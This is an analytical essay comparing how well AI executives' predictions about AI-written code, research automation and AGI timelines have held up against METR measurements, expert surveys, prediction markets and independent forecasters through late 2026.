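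Other leading companies were behind Anthropic or gave less complete figures. Google (2026) said in April that AI generated 75 per cent of its new code, up from half the previous autumn. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported on individuals such as Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who hadn't written any code himself for more than two months. Engineers who build a coding tool are the most likely to use it for everything, so their experience is poor evidence about their colleagues and even poorer evidence about the industry.

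Amodei was answering a question about employment in general, so the fairest reading is that his prediction covered the whole industry. On that reading, it clearly failed. DX, a company that measures developers' productivity, found that AI wrote 22 per cent of merged code in the last quarter of 2025. The Information asked Claude about the prediction after the six months were up, and Claude gave it an F.

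The industry's share of AI-written code then rose quickly. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) described a plateau in the first quarter of 2026. One quarter later, DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) put the share at 51.9 per cent. Developers reported these figures themselves, and DX thinks they better reflect how much work developers hand to AI than how many lines of code it writes.

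Counts of labelled code are far lower because most AI use leaves no label. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) searched almost 590,000 changes to widely used open-source software for explicit signs of AI. Developers often don't leave any, and some tools don't add them. Google's Gemini CLI doesn't by default, according to Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents. In a small sample of public code proposals from the start of December, Amplifying found an agent's label on 17.8 per cent.

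Detecting AI code from its style gives a much higher figure. For *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in the programming language Python. In data ending in 2024, before Amodei made his prediction, it attributed 29 per cent of American developers' functions to AI. That figure comes from Python functions on GitHub and the half a per cent figure from widely used packages, but the gap is too large for the difference in samples alone to explain.

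### Lines of code or finished work?

Amodei told Patel that AI writing 90 per cent of lines of code was "a very weak criterion" and that people had confused it with needing 90 per cent fewer engineers. He described a series of harder milestones. First, AI writes all the code. Next, it does 90 per cent of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including testing and writing memos, and then it does all of today's tasks. Finally, demand for engineers falls by 90 per cent.

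Someone could meet the first milestone and gain surprisingly little. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a week, then also has AI write 900 lines that nobody would have bothered to write before. AI now writes 90 per cent of the lines. If each of its lines is worth a tenth as much as an ordinary one, the value of the engineer's output is:

100 + 900 × 0.1 = 190

An engineer could produce ten times as much code with AI but less than twice as much value. METR (2026) raised this possibility when it estimated how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, suggesting that the extra code might be worth 5 to 20 per cent as much as normal code. At that rate, producing ten times as much code would increase value by 45 to 180 per cent.

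AI also tends to use more lines for the same job. DX found that the median proposed change grew from 44 lines to 72 in the year to June 2026. If AI needs two lines where a person needs one, then when it writes 90 per cent of the lines, it does only about 82 per cent of the work.

Studies of output find the same gap between code and results. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which covers more than 100,000 developers, found that three generations of AI tools together increased the number of code changes by 180 per cent but the number of projects by only 50 per cent. Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI had raised developers' output by 3.6 per cent when it was writing 29 per cent of the functions.

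Measured by the share of tasks completed successfully, even Anthropic hadn't reached 90 per cent by the spring of 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the most open-ended tasks its engineers gave it in May, up from about 26 per cent six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged whether each attempt had succeeded, so the exact percentages are less certain than the increase.

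### Anthropic's "late 2026 or early 2027"

Anthropic submitted recommendations for the White House's AI action plan in March 2025. The submission said powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but the company's blog post about it said "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The post credited this forecast to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which said only that such systems could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. Greenblatt compared these versions in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*.

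The submission's firmest claim was that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Amodei was similarly cautious at the Council on Foreign Relations that month. He expected, with 70 or 80 per cent confidence, that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields in two, three or maybe four years. That range runs from March 2027 to March 2029, so it begins about when the blog post's range ends. Anthropic did publish the blog post, but readers who judge the company only by that post will hold it to the boldest of several versions of its prediction.

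To make the forecast testable, Greenblatt worked out what powerful AI should be able to do. It should automate AI research almost completely, do the remote part of research and development in most scientific fields, and do the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he would count the forecast as wrong. He gave the forecast about a 6 per cent chance of coming true.

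He also worked backwards from March 2027 to see how fast AI would have to improve. He took the timeline in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, and shortened it to 60 per cent of its length.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can usually do alone |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day's engineering work |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks' work |
| September 2026 | 5 times | Many months' work |
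| December 2026 | Not needed | All research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not needed | All AI research |
| March 2027 | Not needed | Everything powerful AI requires |

Progress kept up with this schedule in the spring of 2026. In a March poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's July estimate was more than two times, with one version of the calculation giving 2.33 to 2.66 times. That is close to the schedule's figure for June.

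The length of the tasks AI could do fell behind schedule. METR found that Mythos Preview could complete software tasks that take people at least 16 hours, with a 50 per cent success rate. Greenblatt halves METR's figures to allow for the messier work inside an AI company, which gives eight hours, or one working day. That matches the schedule for March. The June milestone is two working weeks, or 80 hours, so METR's figure would have to rise tenfold, to 160 hours. According to Anthropic, task length had been doubling every four months. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, or 13 months, so AI would go from its April 2026 level to the June milestone by around May 2027.

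The real delay may be shorter, because "at least" 16 hours could mean considerably more and Amodei says progress sped up after the summer. But OpenAI reported in September that people still set its research priorities and judged the results, which is far from the full automation of research engineering that the schedule requires by December. The forecast isn't due yet, but progress would now have to accelerate very suddenly for it to come true. Amodei had already moved most of the probability beyond early 2027 at Davos in January 2026, when he forecast one to two years or a little longer.

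### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI was on course for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

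By mid-August, the company's agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. Fewer researchers were asking colleagues for technical help, and one team had stopped holding its advice sessions.

The evidence that AI could complete tasks on its own is weaker. In over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. That fits the definition, because an intern works under direction and most human interns need help too. But the definition mentions a few days, and those tasks take less than a working day. OpenAI chose the goal, wrote the definition and measured the result, so "met" here means that the company's claim is plausible but nobody outside the company has tested it.

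The second goal is not due until March 2028, and descriptions of it have varied. Bellan described the researcher as fully automated. OpenAI's September announcement described one working "under human supervision", and the June 2026 plan described AI doing a substantial part of the research alongside staff. A system could do that much and still be far from fully automated. Pachocki also presented the dates as internal goals and said they "may be quite wrong", so missing one would mean that a plan had slipped rather than that a confident forecast had failed.

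### Engineers, scientists and office workers

Amodei's January 2026 forecast that AI would do "most, maybe all" of a software engineer's work reaches its deadline in late January 2027. Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that AI could do most of that work by then, but not all of it unless there is a large change in the remaining weeks. Amodei could still claim success, because he said only "maybe" about all of it.

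According to Kahn's summary of Amodei's remarks at Davos, Amodei predicted that AI would do Nobel-level research in several fields within two years, a period that ends in January 2028. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but AI now contributes to its greatest achievements. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. A computer has checked every step of the proof. Alpöge found it with Claude, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). He guided the approach at first, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

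The proof is strong evidence for Amodei's optimism about work that a computer can verify, but weaker evidence about the rest of science. Amodei told Patel that his main remaining doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or making a discovery like CRISPR, the gene-editing method. The proof also would not pass Hassabis's Einstein test, which requires a new theory.

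Anthropic has some evidence from outside mathematics. It gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. But people chose the problem and decided how to score it, and the solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

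In another test, Claude proposed the next step at points where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A judge, also Claude, preferred the best model's suggestion 64 per cent of the time. Where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. So AI could catch some of a good researcher's mistakes but not yet replace their judgement.

The deadline for Amodei's warning about jobs hasn't passed yet. His July 2025 interview with Kantrowitz included a summary of the warning, which was that AI would wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs (transcript by The Singju Post, 2025). American white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, mainly because employers hired fewer people, according to a study Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). Its researchers name AI as a possible cause. The fall is much smaller than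 the one Amodei described, and it began two years before useful coding agents appeared, so AI can't explain all of it.

### Musk's successive dates

Musk told the New York Times in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In March 2024 he posted on X that it would probably be smarter than any single person the following year. Neither had happened by the end of 2025, when the best models still couldn't do many things that ordinary office workers do every day. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, would have won the $1 million bet he offered Musk against the 2024 forecast.

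Musk's predicted dates have moved both earlier and later, and for slightly different milestones, though people often describe him as always predicting AGI for next year. In May 2022 he posted that he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029. In July 2023 he put superintelligence five or six years away, and eight months later he made the forecast for 2025. At Davos in January 2026, after that year had passed, he said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. Someone who has just missed a deadline should usually allow for having misjudged the difficulty, and an extension of one to two years leaves little room for that.

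### Predictions that were too cautious

LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman in January 2022 that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He thought even a "GPT-5000" couldn't learn this, because nobody writes such obvious things down. By early 2023 ChatGPT, then trained only on text, was answering such questions correctly. LeCun could reply that it had learned patterns of words without understanding physics, but he had predicted that it would fail.

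Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 was more careful but still too low. He extended METR's trend and expected AI to succeed at 16-hour tasks half the time by the end of the year. Mythos Preview reached that level in the spring. He also expected research engineers to be about 1.75 times as fast by December, but METR's estimate for Anthropic's researchers had already passed 2 times by July. He doubted Anthropic's date because it required progress well above the trend. Progress did beat the trend, but apparently not by enough to meet that date.

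Executives have underestimated progress too. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold in 2025, to $9–10 billion, and guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. By the third quarter of 2026, revenue was running at about $67 billion a year. If it grows as fast in the fourth quarter as it did in the third, it will reach about $97 billion, again roughly ten times what it was a year earlier. Amodei also said he might not have predicted how far ahead AI would get in coding in particular.

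### What a short record can show

Four of the leaders' predictions in the table have resolved: Amodei's 90 per cent, Altman's research intern and Musk's two failed dates. Only Altman's came true on time. If each prediction had an independent 70 per cent chance of coming true, one success or none in four would happen only about 8 per cent of the time. But Musk's two forecasts named the same year, so they were bound to fail together. Counting them as one raises the figure to 22 per cent, so the record is only weak evidence that the leaders' predictions are less reliable than 70 per cent.

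The results of Amodei's, Altman's and Greenblatt's predictions also share a cause. AI agents became much better at coding between late 2025 and the summer of 2026, which explains why Anthropic's share of AI-written code rose, OpenAI reached its intern goal and Greenblatt's forecast was too low. This improvement doesn't show whether AI will soon learn continuously or invent new theories, which Hassabis thinks AGI requires.

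A single missed forecast can't show how to correct later ones. Amodei's central estimate for the 90 per cent claim was about four and a half months, but Anthropic took around 14 months to approach that share of merged lines. If his forecasts are always three times too short, his January 2026 range for powerful AI becomes three to six years, or 2029 to 2032. If they are always about ten months too early, it becomes late 2027 to late 2028.

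The 90 per cent prediction was vague enough that Amodei thinks it came true, while Greenblatt thinks it probably failed. Greenblatt estimates that he beat Amodei by a little over one "bit", meaning he would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei did. Someone who had trusted them equally should then put the chance that Greenblatt had the better view of AI progress at about 67 per cent. Greenblatt's forecasts for 2026 would lower that figure, because events moved faster than he expected.

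People also remember some predictions better than others, which distorts the record. The Information and Greenblatt both went back to check the 90 per cent claim because it had been so striking. A revenue forecast that proves too low or a research goal met on time attracts less attention. A fair score would need a list of predictions chosen before anyone knew the results. Five of the predictions in the table come due between January 2027 and March 2028, including Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI and OpenAI's automated researcher.

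## How do their views compare with other forecasts?

The independent forecasters who follow frontier companies most closely now expect AGI about as soon as the companies' leaders do, while broader groups of experts expect it much later. In October 2026, Hassabis said AGI was two to three years away. That spring, the median expert on a large, regularly surveyed panel had given 2050. They were answering different questions, but that explains only part of the gap.

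### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), 1,714 people answered, and their combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of this by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. The results didn't appear in a journal until October 2025, so the forecasts are about two years older than the publication date suggests. The survey was still the latest large one when Sarma and colleagues finished their review for RAND in early 2026.

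The 2022 version of the survey had a median of 2060. ChatGPT came out between the two, and the date moved 13 years earlier.

Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for every task. The two dates should be close, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues say the later date also requires businesses to deploy the machines, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what businesses would adopt. More likely, people picture different things when they read "task" and "occupation", and few check whether their answer is consistent with the one they would give to the other question.

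Sarma and colleagues report that the way a question is framed can shift answers by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. Their review describes the 2047 milestone once as machines outperforming people at every task and once as machines doing most jobs as well as a typical person, which is much easier to achieve.

They value surveys because researchers know the technology, and because repeating a question shows how opinion is changing. But no researcher has a track record of predicting AGI, and optimists may be more likely to enter the field. A small set of historical predictions also suggests that people tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked, and the 2047 date was 24 years away when researchers gave it.

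### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. It also surveys the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting shorter-term events. In the first results, presented in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the vast majority of forecasts fell "far short" of AI company leaders' statements about imminent superintelligence.

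The panel answered a question about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. Panel members estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. They then gave the year they would expect this to happen, assuming it did.

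The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance and a median year of 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. All three dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. To get the overall chance, each percentage has to be multiplied by 0.8:

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance therefore reaches 50 per cent around 2057 rather than 2050. This date is approximate, because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median year of 2047.

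The panel has been too cautious about some things that are easier to check. Experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. An expert who spread that 60 per cent evenly over the years to 2040 would have given only about a 5 per cent chance of this happening by then.

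Both examples are good reasons to move the panel's AGI date earlier, but they don't show by how much. They come from programming and mathematics, the fields where computers can most easily check an AI's answers, while the panel's definition of AGI covers every kind of office work.

The institute also corrected its description of one of the first results. It had asked experts what percentage of the panel in 2030 would say that AI progress had matched a "rapid" scenario, then reported the answers as the probability of that scenario. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal showed why these are different. An expert who is certain that 30 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 30, even though they see no chance of a majority choosing it. In spring 2026 the institute avoided this problem by asking for the chance that a majority would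 agree.

### Metaculus

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. *Futures of Intelligence* reports that in February 2026 the Metaculus dates were February 2028 for "weakly general AI" and July 2033, more than five years later, for "general AI".

Sarma and colleagues found that forecasting platforms react to news faster than annual surveys and have a good record on short-term questions. But a platform needs criteria that someone can check, such as passing a set of tests. These are usually easier to meet than a broad definition of AGI, so the forecast dates are earlier. On platforms where people bet money, a question that takes decades to settle attracts few bets, and someone with a stake in AI companies could move the price. Sarma and colleagues also doubt that skill at short-term forecasting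 carries over to unprecedented events.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project uses measured trends to estimate when AGI will arrive. Ajeya Cotra built an influential model of this kind in 2020. It was based on how much computing power it might take to match a human brain, and its median date was about 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that analysts who put newer data into such models get dates around 2030. Sarma and colleagues think the models are useful for making assumptions explicit, but want independent researchers to test them much more rigorously.

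Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, helped write *AI 2027*. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, he and his colleagues relied most on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They wanted to know when AI companies would rather dismiss all their human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, would need to reach about 20, and that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months. A simple version of the calculation is:

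months needed = doubling time × log₂((target − 1) / (current − 1))

This gives 5 × log₂(19 / 1), or about 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. Anthropic's employees had estimated an uplift of 4 in the spring, and their answers over time implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after a correction for one unusually strong model. Those figures give about nine months from April 2026, or early 2027. Kokotajlo therefore made the date more than a year later by discounting what insiders said.

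In its November report on Anthropic's doubled pace, METR guessed that AI had caused roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of such a large effect by then had been less than 4 per cent. In August the group had estimated that AI was progressing 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, but by the time of the update, AI's contribution to its own progress seemed to be five months ahead of that scenario.

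Kokotajlo had previously given an even chance that, before 2029, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human researchers. After METR's report, all the authors thought this would probably happen in 2027. They also gave a chance of between 35 and 65 per cent that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

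They checked the new dates with several simpler calculations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker support than it seems because the calculations rely on much of the same evidence, including METR's estimate and figures from Anthropic. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times, and at 1.3 most of the reason for the revision would disappear. The forecasters published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and acknowledged that the modelling might contain errors.

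### Who moved first?

No group has consistently changed its forecasts before the others. Legg gave his 2028 date in 2011, long before most outsiders took AGI seriously, and forecasts on Metaculus and in surveys of researchers have since moved closer to it. Over the past two years, the estimates of executives and independent forecasters have mostly shifted in the same direction at about the same time.

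OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, made short timelines popular in late 2024 and early 2025. Scepticism grew later in 2025, and then many experts suddenly shortened their forecasts in early 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*. Hassabis's forecasts changed in roughly the same way, moving to later dates in spring 2025 and earlier ones in 2026.

Kokotajlo also moved to later dates, a few months after Hassabis, and then back toward earlier ones. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives his median as 2028 in April 2025, the end of 2029 that August, and December 2030 in January 2026. By April 2026, his date for AI that companies would prefer to all their human programmers had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).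 Hassabis gave his own earlier date the same month.

In the autumn of 2026, the executives gave their new assessments before the other forecasters did. Amodei wrote in September that progress had become drastically faster since the summer, and Hassabis shortened his forecast in October. METR published its estimate on 5 November, and the AI Futures Project changed its dates five days later. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many other people also reconsidered their timelines because of METR's report, although many sceptics remained.

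Forecasters mainly cite measurements, rather than executives' statements, when they revise their timelines. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, based his revision on the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI could complete. The doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Progress had sped up, but without the large jump he had considered possible. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the most important reason for their November revision.

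But METR could make its estimate only because Anthropic had let METR's researchers inside the company. Amodei therefore influenced outside forecasts more by giving METR access than by writing essays. When he reported the acceleration in September, outsiders had reason to doubt him, but METR's estimate then supported his claim. This is some reason to trust executives' statements about what is happening inside their companies now, but it doesn't show that they can predict when AGI will arrive.

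The forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo's August 2025 revision followed a conversation with Greenblatt, and a year later he was still partly deferring to Greenblatt and Lifland on how fast coding uplift was growing. Sarma and colleagues think the move towards earlier dates is more convincing because surveys, platforms and models all show it. This does make a quirk of one method an unlikely explanation, but the people behind these forecasts see the same new AI models and often read each other's work, so they could be making the same mistake.

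### Two views from November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel, who has interviewed several of the executives, was sceptical of short timelines in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He pointed out that AI companies were spending heavily to train models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this would be pointless if the companies were close to AI that learns as people do, because such a system could learn those skills on the job.

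Less than a year later, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months. He expected it to equal the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

He had watched AI advance in fields where a computer can check the answers, especially mathematics, and concluded that AI research might advance in the same way. He published the essay on 13 November, a week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so that result wasn't among his reasons. He also relied on METR's finding that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. His change of mind isn't fully independent of the AI Futures Project's, because Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped him research and write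 the essay.

AI research is like mathematics in that a researcher can often measure whether a new training method has improved a model. But the experiment may take weeks and thousands of chips, while a computer can check a formal proof with little computing power. Someone also has to decide which experiments are worth running. Patel's old objection also remains. He now argues that AI could automate research before it learns as people do, and that the automated researchers could then solve the learning problem.

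Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes a newsletter on language models, draws a different conclusion from the same progress. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), he agrees that AI will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train models across many chips, but he thinks this will make experiments much easier without making the models dramatically different in nature. In his view, researchers at AI companies expect AI to surpass them at their own jobs because they see how fast the engineering is improving, and they may be mistaking progress in one part of their work for progress in all of it.

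Ege Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed these questions on Patel's podcast later in November. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Patel reports that Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, though in the transcript Erdil says 10 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent.

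Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether AI could improve itself enormously without more chips or new data from the real world. Kokotajlo thinks better AI would find ways to get more from the same resources, and the next AI would do so again. This loop might fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks this is possible, but he doesn't think the evidence is strong enough to expect it. The loop would soon stop if experiments or data quickly became the bottleneck.

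Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. That may seem odd beside a 20 per cent chance of an explosion within about two years, but the figures are compatible. Suppose an explosion would bring full automation with it. Erdil then needs another 30 percentage points from the 80 per cent of cases without an early explosion:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.375 = 0.50

His forecast implies only about a 38 per cent chance of full automation by 2040 if there is no early explosion. He sees two very different futures, which a single median date does not show.

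Erdil works at Google DeepMind, so evidently not everyone at a frontier company expects AGI within three years. He and Kokotajlo agree that the difference between a 20 and a 50 per cent chance matters less than it might seem, since either is high enough to call for serious planning.

Some forecasts are now more aggressive than the executives'. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the US government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

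### How large is the gap now?

The table lists these forecasts by definition. Percentages are chances of arrival by the date given.

| Forecaster | Date | What would arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027; 50% by 2047 |
| Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Machines able to do every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
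| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | AI that outdoes strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at limited cost | 20% by 2039; 40% by 2050; 60% by 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Same | 40% by 2047 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | February 2028 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | "General AI" | July 2033 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, if nobody slows development | 35–65% before 2028 |
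| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows development | About 33% within a year |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | Expected by 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | 10–20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |

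The gap between the executives' forecasts and the AI Futures Project's has closed. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about three years later than the middle of Amodei's range. By November, he and his colleagues were giving dates similar to Amodei's for a comparably demanding milestone. Patel has also moved most of the way toward the executives' dates.

The company leaders' forecasts are still about 20 years earlier than the expert panel's. If the panel's 20 per cent chance by 2039 is spread evenly over the years, it gives about a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2030, while Hassabis's October forecast implies a chance well above 50 per cent by then. The panel answered before Astra's release, METR's report and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so its members may have changed their views since.

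There is little sign that this gap has narrowed since 2025. The panel has twice rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose only from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. Between January and October 2026, the midpoint of Hassabis's range for when AGI will arrive shifted to a date more than four years sooner, so he may have moved away from the panel.

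Definitions don't explain much of the remaining difference. Hassabis's definition, which includes inventing new scientific theories, is probably harder to meet than the panel's standard of outperforming professionals at their jobs. The panel also requires the system to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and most of the panel must agree that it is AGI. Meeting these conditions could take several years after a company first builds such a system, but it would take 20 only if AGI remained unavailable, too expensive or disputed for that long. Most of the gap is therefore a disagreement about how fast the technology will improve.
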